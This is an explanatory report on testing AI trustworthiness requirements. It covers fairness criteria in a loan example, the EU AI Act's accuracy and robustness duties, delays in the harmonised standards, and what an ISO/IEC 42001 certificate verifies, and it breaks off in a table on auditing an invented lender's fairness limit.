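# How AI trustworthiness requirements are tested, and why there is no consistent method

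## What it takes to show that an AI system is trustworthy

Laws and technical standards require AI systems to be accurate, robust, fair, transparent and safe. To check such a requirement, an assessor needs data to run the system on, something to measure, and a pass threshold. For most of these properties there is no agreed procedure, so two competent assessors can reach opposite verdicts on the same system without either making a mistake. Audits of organisations fill part of the gap by checking whether a company has rules for its AI work and follows them, but they don't test the AI or evaluate the rules themselves.

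The umbrella term for these properties is trustworthiness. Its standard definition comes from *Trustworthiness* (2022), a vocabulary from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC), which write international technical standards together. It defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". Stakeholders are those who make a decision and all those it can affect. Verifiability matters most here, and a note to the definition explains that it includes measurability and objective evidence. A system that works well therefore falls short if its owner cannot show that it does.

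In *Developing AI Trust*, Razin and Alexander (2024) treat trust as a state of mind in the person who relies on a system and trustworthiness as a property of the system, and they warn that either can exist without the other. They add that trustworthiness depends on the setting and that different people need different evidence of it. For example, a regulator deciding whether to approve a system needs different evidence from an operator deciding whether to switch it on.

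ISO/IEC divides trustworthiness into characteristics and gives fifteen examples: accountability, accuracy, authenticity, availability, controllability, integrity, privacy, quality, reliability, resilience, robustness, safety, security, transparency and usability. Fairness is not on the list, but it appears in an earlier ISO/IEC overview of trustworthiness in AI, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology* (2022). That overview defines fairness as the absence of inappropriate bias, so the difficulty lies in deciding which biases are inappropriate.

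The definitions also differ between documents. The 2022 vocabulary defines robustness as a system's ability to maintain its level of performance under "a variety of circumstances", whereas the source definition used "any" circumstances, which is much harder to show. The online comparison *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?* compares three ISO/IEC definitions of autonomy. One requires that a system be able to change its own goal or domain of use without outside intervention, while another requires only that it work for long periods without a human, as a thermostat does.

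### From "be fair" to a verdict

Suppose a bank uses an AI system to screen loan applications from two groups of 1,000 applicants each, and a rule requires the system to be fair. The requirement is the sentence in the rule, and the characteristic is fairness. The assessor then needs a criterion, a concrete condition that decides whether the requirement is met, and choosing one is difficult.

| | Group A | Group B |
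| --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants who would repay | 700 | 500 |
| Applicants the system approves | 660 | 500 |
| Approval rate among those who would repay | 90% | 90% |
| Share of approved loans that default | 4.5% | 10% |

One possible criterion is that both groups should have the same approval rate. By this criterion, the system disadvantages group B, because it approves 50% of that group's applicants and 66% of the other group's. Another is that people who would repay should have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to. The system meets this criterion, so by this measure it is fair. A third is that approved loans should carry the same risk in both groups, and by this measure the bank is, if anything, too lenient with group B.

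No system can satisfy all three requirements here. Let *b* be the share of a group that would repay, *t* the share of those people whom the system approves, and *r* the group's overall approval rate. The share of approved loans that borrowers repay is then *tb/r*. If *t* and *r* are equal across the groups but *b* is not, *tb/r* must differ. Somebody must therefore choose which requirements to meet, and the word "fair" in the rule doesn't specify which ones.

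If the assessor chooses approval rates, the metric could be the difference between the two rates or their ratio. The ratio is 50 divided by 66, or about 0.76, so the system fails if the threshold is 0.8 and passes if it is 0.75.

The remaining link is the test procedure, a written method that another laboratory could repeat. It has to specify which applications to use, from which months, and how to determine each applicant's group. Some criteria make such a procedure very hard to write. The second criterion above depends on whether rejected applicants would have repaid, which the bank never finds out because it didn't lend them the money.

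The procedure also needs a decision rule for uncertainty. PJLA's *Conformity Assessment Schemes* (2026), a slide deck from an accreditation body, says that a laboratory asked for a pass or fail must apply a rule that accounts for measurement uncertainty. The choice of rule can change the result. With 1,000 applicants per group, a 95% confidence interval around the ratio of 0.76 runs from roughly 0.70 to 0.82. Using the same data, metric and threshold, a laboratory that fails a system only when the whole interval is below 0.8 would pass this one, while a laboratory that passes a system only when the whole interval is above 0.8 would fail it.

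Standards usually state the requirement and define the characteristic, and they sometimes offer a choice of metrics. They tend to leave open which metric to use, what threshold to apply and exactly how to run the test. The overview adopted by the Bureau of Indian Standards excludes levels of trustworthiness from its scope. Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* that governance frameworks typically do not prescribe a unified set of operational metrics across language models, agents and systems that handle several media.

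Raza and colleagues propose mapping scores from many different tests onto a common scale from 0 to 4. They give an AI agent the lowest safety score once its rate of unsafe actions reaches 0.20. This rule is clear and usable, but another group could choose 0.05 with as much support from the standards. Raza and colleagues also call empirical validation of their framework an essential next step.

There is a decent argument for leaving the lower links open, because a general standard has to cover both film recommenders and diagnostic tools, and an error rate that nobody minds in the first could be intolerable in the second. The *German Standardization Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), by Germany's national standards institute, DIN, and its electrotechnical counterpart, DKE, takes roughly this position. It describes a cascade from ethical requirements to application-specific ones to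 technical ones, and says that turning reliability requirements into target values requires knowledge of the particular domain. Someone with that knowledge then has to set the values, and if the bank does this alone, it decides what its own system must achieve to pass.

### Two questions that share a name

"Validating a requirement" can mean checking whether the system meets the criterion or whether the criterion captures the characteristic. For example, the bank could raise its ratio from 0.76 to 1.0 by turning away 160 more people from group A. The system would then meet the equal-approval criterion, but nobody in group B would be better off. Further testing of the system can't settle whether that is fair, because the question is about the criterion.

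The distinction between verification and validation partly clarifies what has to be shown. Verification, in the overview adopted by the Bureau of Indian Standards, means confirming with objective evidence that a system fulfils specified requirements, or that it "was built right". If the bank's specification demands a ratio of at least 0.8 on last year's applications, computing that ratio is verification. Validation means confirming that the system fulfils the requirements of a specific intended use, or that it is the right system to build. A loan model developed on salaried employees might meet every line of its specification and still be useless for the self-employed.

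Razin and Alexander describe a much graver mismatch between testing and use, in the US Army's Patriot air-defence system. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, testing included a few intercept flights against aircraft, tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated trajectories. During the war, friendly aircraft flew tens of thousands of sorties, many with features that had not appeared in the tests. Patriot shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. Razin and Alexander point to many contributing causes, including training that had taught operators to trust the system, so this was not purely a failure of testing. But success in the tests was weak evidence of how the system would perform under the conditions of the war.

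Neither definition quite covers the second question, whether a criterion captures its characteristic. Checking this can be called validating the criterion, as long as it is clear that the criterion is being examined rather than the system. The corresponding property of a test is its validity, the degree to which it measures what it is meant to measure.

Reproducibility is the degree to which different laboratories get the same result when they follow the same procedure. A test can easily be reproducible without measuring what it is meant to measure, or the reverse. For example, a fairness test might check only whether ethnicity is among a loan system's input fields. Every laboratory would get the same answer, but the test would be nearly useless because a postcode can carry much of the same information. A panel of lending experts who read a few hundred decisions might come closer to assessing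 what people mean by fairness, but a second panel might well disagree with the first.

Raza and colleagues make both properties principles of their framework, though their version of reproducibility requires only that the evaluator document enough for someone else to repeat the work. Such records are necessary, but the only way to learn whether a second laboratory gets the same number is to have it repeat the evaluation.

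### What a certificate covers

Conformity assessment means demonstrating that something fulfils requirements, whether by testing, inspection, audit or certification. It is an old and very large industry. ISO's *Delivering supply chain confidence* cites an OECD figure that 80% of trade involves some testing, calibration, inspection or certification.

DIN and DKE classify assessors by their interest in the outcome. In a first-party assessment, the assessor is the bank or the company that sold it the loan system. In a second-party assessment, it is a prospective customer. A third party is independent of both, and certification is by definition third-party work. DIN and DKE also set out a neutrality principle, which says that whoever writes a requirement must word it so that it makes no difference who assesses it. "An approval ratio of at least 0.8, by this procedure, on these data" comes much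 closer to meeting this principle than "be fair" on its own, which clearly fails it.

An assessment can examine a product, a process, a person or an organisation's management system, which is the set of policies, roles, processes and records the organisation uses to pursue its objectives. The loan system could have documents about all four, and they would mean quite different things.

| Object | What the issuing body declares | Standard for the issuing body |
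| --- | --- | --- |
| Product, in a laboratory test | This version of the loan system gave these results under this method | ISO/IEC 17025 |
| Product, process or service, in certification | The loan system, or the process for developing it, meets the listed requirements | ISO/IEC 17065 |
| Management system, in an audit | The bank's way of organising its AI work meets the management-system standard | ISO/IEC 17021-1 |
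| Person, in an examination | This developer or auditor has the listed competence | ISO/IEC 17024 |

Inspection bodies have their own standard, ISO/IEC 17020. ISO's *Conformity assessment* gives regular fire extinguisher checks as an example of their work. A product certifier may run tests and inspections itself or use results from others.

The management-system row is the easiest to misread. The auditor examines the organisation's processes, roles and competence to run them, for instance against ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard for AI. ANSI's *ISO Management System vs Conformity Assessment Standards* states that meeting such standards can assure stakeholders that an organisation's goals "are appropriate and will be achieved". That is a strong conclusion to draw about the bank's fairness goal from such an audit, because the auditor can establish that the bank set an approval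 ratio of 0.8 as its goal, assigned someone to monitor it and kept the records, but doesn't have to run any loan applications through the system to do so.

The standards in the right-hand column cover the competence, impartiality and consistent operation of assessment bodies, as ANSI explains. They make it more likely that a laboratory will carry out a fairness test properly, but they don't contain the test itself.

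That distinction is visible in the list of relevant standards that DIN and DKE compiled in 2022. The list puts requirements for the object being assessed (here the AI system), specifications of test methods, and requirements for assessment bodies on separate levels. The first group has more than fifty entries, many of them about AI. The group for test methods has nine, none specific to AI. Three of those concern declarations and marks of conformity, and six concern the evaluation of IT security. Some documents in the first group, such as one on assessing classification performance, also deal with measurement. Still, laboratories had rules for their own conduct and many requirements for AI systems, but little on how to test whether a system met them.

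### The German diagnosis of 2020

Standards bodies had seen the problem early. In November 2020, after about a year of work with some 300 experts, the German organisations DIN and DKE published the first edition of their *German Standardization Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). It identified more than 70 standardisation needs and made five overarching recommendations. The fourth addressed a lack of "reliable quality criteria and test procedures for AI systems", which DIN and DKE presented mainly as a threat to growth and competitiveness. They asked for a national programme, "Trusted AI", to lay the groundwork for reproducible, standardised tests of properties such as reliability, robustness, performance and functional safety. In the foreword, the heads of the project wrote that the necessary quality metrics and test profiles still needed considerable research.

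By October 2022, according to the second edition, 35 of the 46 needs addressed to standards committees had been taken up in existing or new projects, including one on criteria and methods for technical tests of AI. The other eleven had stalled because the committees lacked AI expertise or the needs were still too vague.

The top recommendation of the second edition, which had more than 570 contributors, was a conformity assessment and certification programme for trustworthy AI. DIN and DKE reported that researchers could already measure how robust some models were to attacks, but had no reference values for ranking the results. The European Union's AI Act, then still a draft, set reliability requirements for high-risk systems, but DIN and DKE noted that translating these into quantitative measures and target values "remains open so far".

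## The EU AI Act's accuracy and robustness requirement

The European Union's AI Act, published in July 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate and robust, but it became law before there was an agreed way to test for either property. The Act puts most of its duties on providers, the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own name. Annex III lists eight areas of high-risk use, including education, recruitment and law enforcement. It also lists systems that assess people's creditworthiness, so the loan system in the earlier example would have to comply.

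### What Article 15 demands

Article 15(1) requires a high-risk system to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently in those respects throughout its lifecycle. The Act gives no figure for any of the three. Article 15(3) requires the provider to declare the level of accuracy, and the metrics it used, in the instructions for use.

The loan system decides correctly on 1,800 of its 2,000 applicants, so it is 90% accurate. It approves 1,080 people who would repay and refuses 720 who would not, though a real bank could only estimate the 720 figure. Whether 90% is appropriate depends partly on how many applicants would repay. Here 60% would, so approving everyone would be 60% accurate, and 90% seems good by comparison. If 95% would repay, approving everyone would be 95% accurate, and a 90% accurate system would be less accurate than no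 screening. An assessor can check that the provider has declared a metric and a level, and can recompute the level given the data, but Article 15 provides no way to judge whether that level is too low.

Robustness is even harder to test than accuracy. Under Article 15(4), systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on assessing robustness under the Act, argues that a system's robustness depends on which aspect of performance should stay stable, which disturbances the system must withstand and where it will operate, so a tester has to specify these first. For example, the loan system could easily pass a test of whether it stays accurate despite typing errors in the income field, but fail a test of whether it stays accurate during a recession.

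The Act's legal terms don't quite match the technical ones either. Machine-learning researchers usually count resistance to adversarial examples (inputs crafted to make a model err) as a kind of robustness, but Article 15(5) puts it under cybersecurity. As a result, tests with crafted inputs and tests with ordinary typing errors can end up in different standards. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) try to connect the legal terms to machine-learning research.

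Article 15(2) requires the European Commission, the EU's executive, to "encourage, as appropriate, the development of benchmarks and measurement methodologies", working with organisations such as metrology and benchmarking authorities. This duty is fairly weak because it has no deadline and can be met even if no method is ever developed. The paragraph shows that lawmakers knew in 2024 that the measurement methods still needed work.

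### How a standard could make "appropriate" checkable

Since 1985, EU product legislation has set essential requirements and left the technical details to harmonised standards, as the European Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman. The Commission requests a standard, and private standards organisations write it. For AI, these organisations are the European standards body CEN and its electrotechnical counterpart CENELEC. If the Commission finds that the standard properly covers the legal requirements, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

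Under Article 40, a system that conforms to a cited standard is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) describes this as a shift in the burden of evidence. The provider can point to a shared method instead of defending its own approach in detail.

A standard for accuracy could, for example, specify which metrics credit-scoring providers should report, how they should draw the test sample and how they should state the uncertainty. If it also set a minimum accuracy, or a rule for deriving one, an assessor could decide whether a system's accuracy is "appropriate". This would be especially useful because providers often assess their own systems. For most Annex III uses, including credit scoring, Article 43 provides for assessment by internal control, without an outside body.

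The Commission has a checklist for deciding whether a standard is good enough to cite. According to the Commission's reply, the text should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible and suitable for showing compliance objectively. Requirements should also concern the product, not the competence or resources of the company behind it. In February 2025 about a dozen officials applied the checklist to all the draft standards for the AI Act. The main problems they found were the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope.

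### A timetable that slipped

The Commission sent its request to CEN and CENELEC on 22 May 2023, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. That was more than a year before the Act was published. The original deadline was 30 April 2025, which would have left providers 15 months before the high-risk duties took effect on 2 August 2026. JTC 21, the joint committee responsible for the work, missed that deadline. The Commission amended the request in 2025 to match the final law.

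In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted measures they acknowledged were exceptional. According to *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. A draft that did well at public enquiry, when national members and others comment on it, could skip the final formal vote, and any comments would wait for the next version. The target was the fourth quarter of 2026, so even on the accelerated plan most of the standards were due after the legal duties began.

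The quality management draft, prEN 18286, was the first to reach enquiry, on 30 October 2025 ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). Drafts on cybersecurity, risk management and logging followed in May 2026. By July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed EN 18286 as published.

*EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the duties for Annex III systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. A second group of high-risk systems has until August 2028. The postponement gave the standards committee more time, but "appropriate" is still undefined.

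The Commission had not cited any standard for the AI Act when it answered the Ombudsman in February 2026. It has since cited EN 18286. The Commission announced on 19 October 2026 that the reference was in the Official Journal, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* on the Spanish engineering portal Ingenieros.es.

This standard supports Article 17, which requires providers to run a quality management system that includes written procedures for examining, testing and validating their AI systems before, during and after development. The company that built the loan system can use EN 18286 as evidence that it has such procedures and organises them properly. The standard doesn't create a presumption that 90% accuracy is enough.

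### Which draft carries accuracy and robustness

The number of the draft on accuracy and robustness has changed. It was originally planned as Part 2 of a framework called prEN 18229, with Part 1 covering logging, transparency and human oversight, according to an earlier list from Portail Qualité. Serbia's standards institute (ISS) carried a draft of Part 2 under the accuracy and robustness title, and the comment period closed on 6 January 2026, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework*.

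By July the framework had three parts, on logging, transparency and human oversight, and Luxembourg's list no longer included a part on accuracy or robustness. Both topics returned in August as separate projects, Part 4 on accuracy and Part 5 on robustness. DIN's entries for *AI trustworthiness framework* give 4 August 2026 as the start date for both.

Other documents still reflect the old plan. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has published a non-binding guide to robustness to help providers until the standards arrive. It directs readers to the forthcoming prEN 18229-2, but that number now belongs to the transparency draft. The risk-management draft of May 2026 cites Part 1 as covering logging, transparency and human oversight, but the Part 1 draft that went to enquiry that month covers only logging.

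The main parts of the programme stood as follows in the second half of 2026.

| Standard or draft | Subject | Latest recorded step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EN 18286 | Quality management system | Published by July 2026, cited in October |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Sent to enquiry, May 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Sent to enquiry, 7 May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Sent to enquiry, 28 May 2026 |
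| prEN 18229-2 and 18229-3 | Transparency; human oversight | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18281 | Evaluation methods for accurate computer vision | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18283 and 18284 | Bias; quality and governance of datasets | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment framework | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-4 and 18229-5 | Accuracy; robustness | Separate projects begun, 4 August 2026 |

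The programme does include some work on measuring accuracy. For instance, prEN 18281 covers computer vision, so it could help the maker of a face-recognition system but not the bank.

EN 18286 took almost a year to go from the start of enquiry to citation. At that pace, the accuracy draft would need to enter enquiry by about mid-December 2026 for the Commission to cite it before the new deadline of 2 December 2027. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reported in October that the Commission has proposed changes to speed up European standardisation. However, a reform of the whole system may come too late for these drafts.

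### Why a management standard came first

The first standard the committee finished for the Act's high-risk requirements covers quality management, or how a company should organise itself, while the standards on accuracy and robustness are far behind. One natural explanation is that the committee was held up on the standards that need a test method, which the first did not. A quality-management standard can require a provider to have a test procedure without specifying what the procedure measures, but an accuracy standard that did the same would not fulfil its main purpose.

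This probably explains some of the delay, but it is a poor explanation for delays elsewhere in the programme. The quality-management draft entered enquiry 50 days later than scheduled (iTeh Standards, *prEN 18286*). The cybersecurity draft was more than eight months late (iTeh Standards, *prEN 18282*). The logging draft, which needs a performance benchmark least, was more than fifteen months late (iTeh Standards, *AI trustworthiness framework*).

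The logging draft ties its requirements to the kind of harm a system could cause. For example, if a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, the provider must keep logs long enough to identify the harm and attribute it. An assessor can check much of this by comparing the provider's risk analysis with its retention schedule, so the lack of a test method is unlikely to be why the logging standard is over a year late. Some of the delay may come from the earlier plan, in which the same document also had to cover transparency and human oversight.

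The cybersecurity draft also does not fit the simple explanation well. Cybersecurity is a technical property, and Article 15 requires it in the same sentence as accuracy and robustness. Yet the draft reached enquiry in May 2026 and, according to iTeh Standards' summary, provides objective criteria for judging whether a solution adequately achieves a goal related to a vulnerability.

A shortage of people is another plausible cause. StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements* is a public appeal for specialists in those two subjects to join the drafting. Reorganisation may also have contributed, since the committee split up the framework after the Commission criticised the structure and scope of its drafts. Review took time too. According to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), the committee finalised the risk-management draft in December 2025 and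 sent it to the Commission before enquiry. Enquiry began only in May.

The quality-management group also had more to build on, because companies have used management-system standards for decades. It finished first even though it had to write a new standard. The European Commission had ruled that the nearest existing one, ISO/IEC 42001, was unsuitable for Article 17 because its concept of risk and overall objective were too different from the Act's.

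The committee's minutes would make these causes easier to weigh, but they are not public. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns on corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman about this and about the lack of information on whose interests the experts represent. The European Commission replied that draft standards have no legal effect before citation, and that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not satisfied and asked the Commission on 27 November 2026 to make the process more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

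### Why the tests are hard to write

Writing a common test for accuracy or robustness is technically hard, and Bisconti and Galisai explain the reasons well. Bisconti has first-hand experience of the process: StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists him among the experts involved in the transparency draft.

Many AI systems produce partly random outputs. A system that uses a language model to sort benefit claims might get 452 of 500 test cases right on Monday and 447 on Tuesday, with the same inputs and settings. If the threshold is 90%, it would pass on Monday and fail on Tuesday. The laboratory could make the outputs repeatable by fixing the random seed, the hardware and the software versions. But the live service may run on many machines under changing loads, so the repeatable test would measure accuracy under conditions that users never meet.

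Bisconti and Galisai therefore suggest that two laboratories should get measurements that agree within stated limits, without needing identical outputs. A laboratory would first measure the system with all conditions fixed, then vary them in a controlled way and report how much the result changes. I think this is right, but somebody still has to decide how much change is acceptable.

Results also depend on data that the provider may not control. The supplier of the loan system might have bought repayment records from a company that didn't document which borrowers it had left out. Data is an important source of failure, but a standard that demanded full control over all of it would rule out a lot of legitimate development. Bisconti and Galisai want the amount of evidence to depend on the risk, which is sensible, but two assessors could easily disagree about how much evidence a given risk requires.

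Evaluation methods are immature, and a model that scores well on a benchmark may do worse on slightly different data. In 2019 Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, by closely following the original procedure. Existing image classifiers were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new set. Neither test set was obviously wrong, so a standard that used ImageNet-style accuracy as its metric would also have to specify which photographs to use.

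Researchers had not agreed on metrics when the Act became law. In 2024 Louise McCormack and Malika Bendechache surveyed the literature on evaluating trustworthy AI and found inconsistent metrics even for similar uses. Their survey predates the current drafts, but the inconsistency it found helps explain why the committee couldn't simply write down existing practice.

Bisconti and Galisai argue that a single score isn't enough to test for bias or manipulation, because the result depends heavily on context. With language models, harmful behaviour can also emerge from particular combinations of prompts and tools. Testers need a range of scenarios and attacks that they update as new attacks appear. It is hard to specify these tests precisely enough for two laboratories to run them in the same way while still allowing for updates after publication.

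The system can also change after the test. If the bank's supplier retrains the model every quarter, an accuracy figure from January may not describe the system that refuses an applicant in June. The Act uses the term "substantial modification" for large, unplanned changes that affect compliance, but smaller updates and shifts in the applicant population can add up without any one of them looking substantial. Repeating the full evaluation each time could be too expensive, so a standard has to separate what the provider can monitor continuously from what needs a new test.

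Finally, thresholds differ between sectors, as with the film recommenders and diagnostic tools mentioned earlier. Bisconti and Galisai point out that even within one sector, the AI is usually only one component of a larger system. The danger from a system that predicts equipment failure depends on how operators read its estimates and whether false alarms have led them to ignore it, which a test of the model alone would not measure.

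Better statistics and record-keeping would ease most of these problems, but they can't determine where to set the threshold. A laboratory can measure how well a system performs and find, for instance, that the loan system refuses 10% of the people who would repay. Whether 10% is acceptable is a value judgment that depends on how bad it is to refuse a reliable borrower compared with lending to someone who defaults.

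### General methods and sector thresholds

Bisconti and Galisai propose two layers of standards. General standards would set the methods and the form of the evidence by describing families of tests, requiring confidence intervals and specifying what the provider must document. Sector profiles would then specify which of the metrics to use and set the thresholds.

In one of their examples, a general robustness standard defines tests for unfamiliar data, performance under stress and calibration (whether a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right). A clinical profile for triage would use those tests and set a minimum sensitivity and specificity, the shares of sick and healthy patients whom the system classifies correctly. It would also state how common the disease should be in the test population and require calibration to hold across specified demographic groups. A profile for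 rail transport could use the same tests with different thresholds, so laboratories could reuse their tools and expertise.

*Lost in Vagueness* also proposes a multi-layered framework that takes context into account. It notes that the Commission's request explicitly recognised the need for a range of technical options that providers could assess in light of a system's purpose, but that the planned standards were general and did not yet offer that much detail. The layered approach therefore has some support beyond one white paper, though both works argue for the design without showing that laboratories using it would reach the same verdicts.

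The division spares committees from having to choose one error rate for every kind of AI. The general standard could still specify how to measure accuracy. If every lender had to measure it the same way, the figures in their instructions for use would at least be comparable.

But the proposal depends on someone writing the profiles. Luxembourg's July list of the European committee's main projects includes guidance on risk management in critical digital infrastructure, but no profile for lending, recruitment or education. The new accuracy draft is "not specific to any particular sector", according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*. The proposal is easiest to carry out in sectors such as medicine and transport, the source of Bisconti and Galisai's most developed examples, because profile writers there can draw on health technology assessment or existing rules for functional safety.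 Recruiters have no comparable tradition of certifying how often a hiring decision may be wrong.

Sector expertise doesn't remove the disagreement about norms either. Banks, borrowers and regulators could all accept the same test results and still want different limits on wrongful refusals. A profile would need a legitimate way to choose between these limits, and Bisconti and Galisai say little about who should decide. They suggest that where thresholds are unknown, providers could release a system in stages and watch for early signs of harm. This may be reasonable for a low-stakes tool, but with the loan system, some of the first applicants could be wrongly refused before the provider learns what the threshold should be.

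Until profiles arrive, the decision is likely to fall to the provider. CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) already takes this approach. It requires providers to set objective criteria for which risks are acceptable, but it "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Its testing clause covers the test plan, testing in real-world conditions and reporting. An assessor can therefore check whether the bank's supplier set a limit on wrongful refusals, planned a test and met the limit. A system with a wrongful refusal rate of 10% passes if the supplier set the limit at 15%, but an identical system from a more cautious competitor that chose 5% fails.

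The accuracy standard could end up with the same gap. If it lets providers set the threshold and the Commission cites it before there is a profile for lending, a bank's supplier could choose its own accuracy level and claim a presumption that it is "appropriate". The Commission could refuse to cite such a standard, because its checklist warns against arbitrary choices, but providers would then have no harmonised standard for accuracy when the duties begin. As a fallback, Article 41 lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning any at that stage, but that it might issue guidance and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

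## What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate verifies

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate means that an outside auditor examined how an organisation manages its AI work and found that it meets the standard. It doesn't mean that the auditor tested the AI. The compliance firm Speeki warns customers that certification does not mean that "every individual AI system has been approved or validated".

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023 for organisations of any size that provide or use AI. CEN and CENELEC adopted the text unchanged as a European standard in March 2026. Following it does not create a presumption of compliance with the EU's AI Act. CEN and CENELEC wrote a separate quality-management standard, EN 18286, for the Act.

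Suppose a lender called Alder uses its own AI models to decide on mortgages and car loans, and a chatbot to answer customers' questions. Alder wants a certificate. (Alder is invented, and so are all its figures.)

### What Alder decides before the auditor arrives

Alder first sets the scope of its management system. Alder can include the two loan models and leave out the chatbot, provided it considers its circumstances and the people affected and writes the scope down. In ISO/IEC 42001, "organization" means only the part of the company inside the scope, and "top management" means whoever runs that part. A certificate can therefore cover a single department of a large bank.

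Alder then lists the parties with an interest in its AI, such as applicants and the financial regulator, works out what they require, and decides which of those requirements the management system will address. Its managers must adopt an AI policy that commits Alder to meeting applicable requirements, so it can't simply ignore discrimination law. Within those limits, the company sets its own objectives.

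The standard also requires criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. Alder decides that the approval rates of applicant groups A and B may differ by at most 2 percentage points. It could have chosen a different metric or limit, because the standard specifies neither. *Management System Support for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Mock, Schmitz et al., 2021), a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, describes this as a general feature of management-system standards. Such standards "are not value-based" and instead help an organisation build a system around its own context.

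Alder now has to assess both risks and impacts. The standard defines risk broadly, as the "effect of uncertainty", which includes effects on Alder itself. Its risk assessment might record that wrongly refusing good borrowers loses business and could lead to a fine. The impact assessment covers consequences for individuals, groups and societies, such as a family that can't buy a house because the model misjudged them. Mock and colleagues point out that the impact assessment sets the AI standard apart from other management-system standards.

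To deal with what it finds, Alder chooses controls, which are measures that maintain or change a risk. Annex A of the standard provides a reference list. Alder records its choices in a statement of applicability, which lists every control it needs and justifies each inclusion or exclusion. If it bought no data or models from outside, it could leave out a control on suppliers and explain why. It could also add its own controls. But Davies notes in *ISO standard offers AI Management System template* that anyone seeking certification must implement the standard's main clauses.

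A note in the standard says that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect". For example, Alder might require a loan officer to review every refusal and then find that the officers nearly always agree with the model.

### The control on verification and validation

The control closest to product testing is A.6.2.4, "AI system verification and validation". It is one of seven life-cycle controls listed by the AI Verify Foundation (2024), a Singaporean body that compared the standard with its own assessment framework. The others cover requirements, design records, deployment, monitoring, technical documentation and event logs.

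The organisation must document its verification and validation procedures and specify how and when to use them, according to the paraphrase in *A.6.2.4*, a page from the compliance software company Cyberday. Alder's procedure might be to run each new version of a model on 1,000 recent applications from each group and calculate the difference in approval rates. If the difference exceeds 2 percentage points, the version can't go live. The head of credit risk has to sign the result, and the team repeats the test every quarter.

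This test procedure has data, a metric and a threshold, but Alder wrote it, and another certified lender could use different data and a different metric.

The rest of the annexes call for related documents. In *How ISO/IEC 42001 guides organisations toward Trustworthy AI*, Levene, a researcher at the UK's National Physical Laboratory, mentions a justification for developing the system and a list of metrics for judging whether it performs as intended. He questions whether the metrics used for ordinary software are good enough for AI. He also notes that the standard doesn't mention generalisability, which is how well a model performs on data it wasn't trained on. Alder's model could stay within the limit on last year's applicants and exceed it when Alder starts lending in a new region.

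For this control, the auditor would look at the written procedure, the test report for each version, the release approvals and the records of any failures. The auditor can find breaches of the procedure by comparing these documents, without running the model. For example, if version 4 went live on 3 March and its test report is from 10 March, Alder broke its own rule. The same is true if the procedure requires 1,000 applications per group and the report covers 300.

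The same records can also be useful for meeting other requirements. The British standards body BSI (2026) matches A.6.2.4 with the AI Act's rules on testing and with the verification and validation clause in the draft that later became EN 18286.

### The audits

Alder must first audit its own management system. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, a consultancy, this internal audit checks the system against both the organisation's own requirements and those of the standard. The internal auditor must also establish that people use the system, because complete documentation is not enough.

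The external audit has two stages. *ISO/IEC 42001*, a guide from the audit firm Sensiba, places stage 1 in the fifth month, after four months of preparation. In stage 1, the auditor reviews the documents and the design of the management system, and checks that essentials such as the statement of applicability, the impact assessment and the internal audit exist. In stage 2, from the sixth to the eighth month, the auditor assesses how the controls and business processes work.

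If Alder passes the audit, it receives a certificate that is valid for three years. The auditor returns for surveillance audits in the first and second years, and Alder needs a full recertification audit before the certificate expires.

This arrangement comes from older management-system standards. Mock and colleagues describe how Germany's Federal Office for Information Security certifies organisations against ISO/IEC 27001, the standard for information security. An auditor reads the documents, then visits the site to check whether the security measures are adequate, correct and effective. The auditor reports to the certification body, which decides whether to certify the organisation. Because the measures must be adequate, the auditor has some room to object to a weak one, but adequacy depends on the risks and goals the organisation has set out.

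### How to check a rule without running a test

In stage 2, the auditor establishes whether, where and how far the organisation has put a criterion into practice, which can be called the criterion's level of application. This fits ISO/IEC 42001's definition of an audit as a process for determining "the extent to which the audit criteria are fulfilled". For Alder's limit of 2 points, the auditor could proceed as follows.

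| Question | Evidence | Possible finding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Has Alder adopted the limit? | Approved policy, risk criteria | Approved in January |
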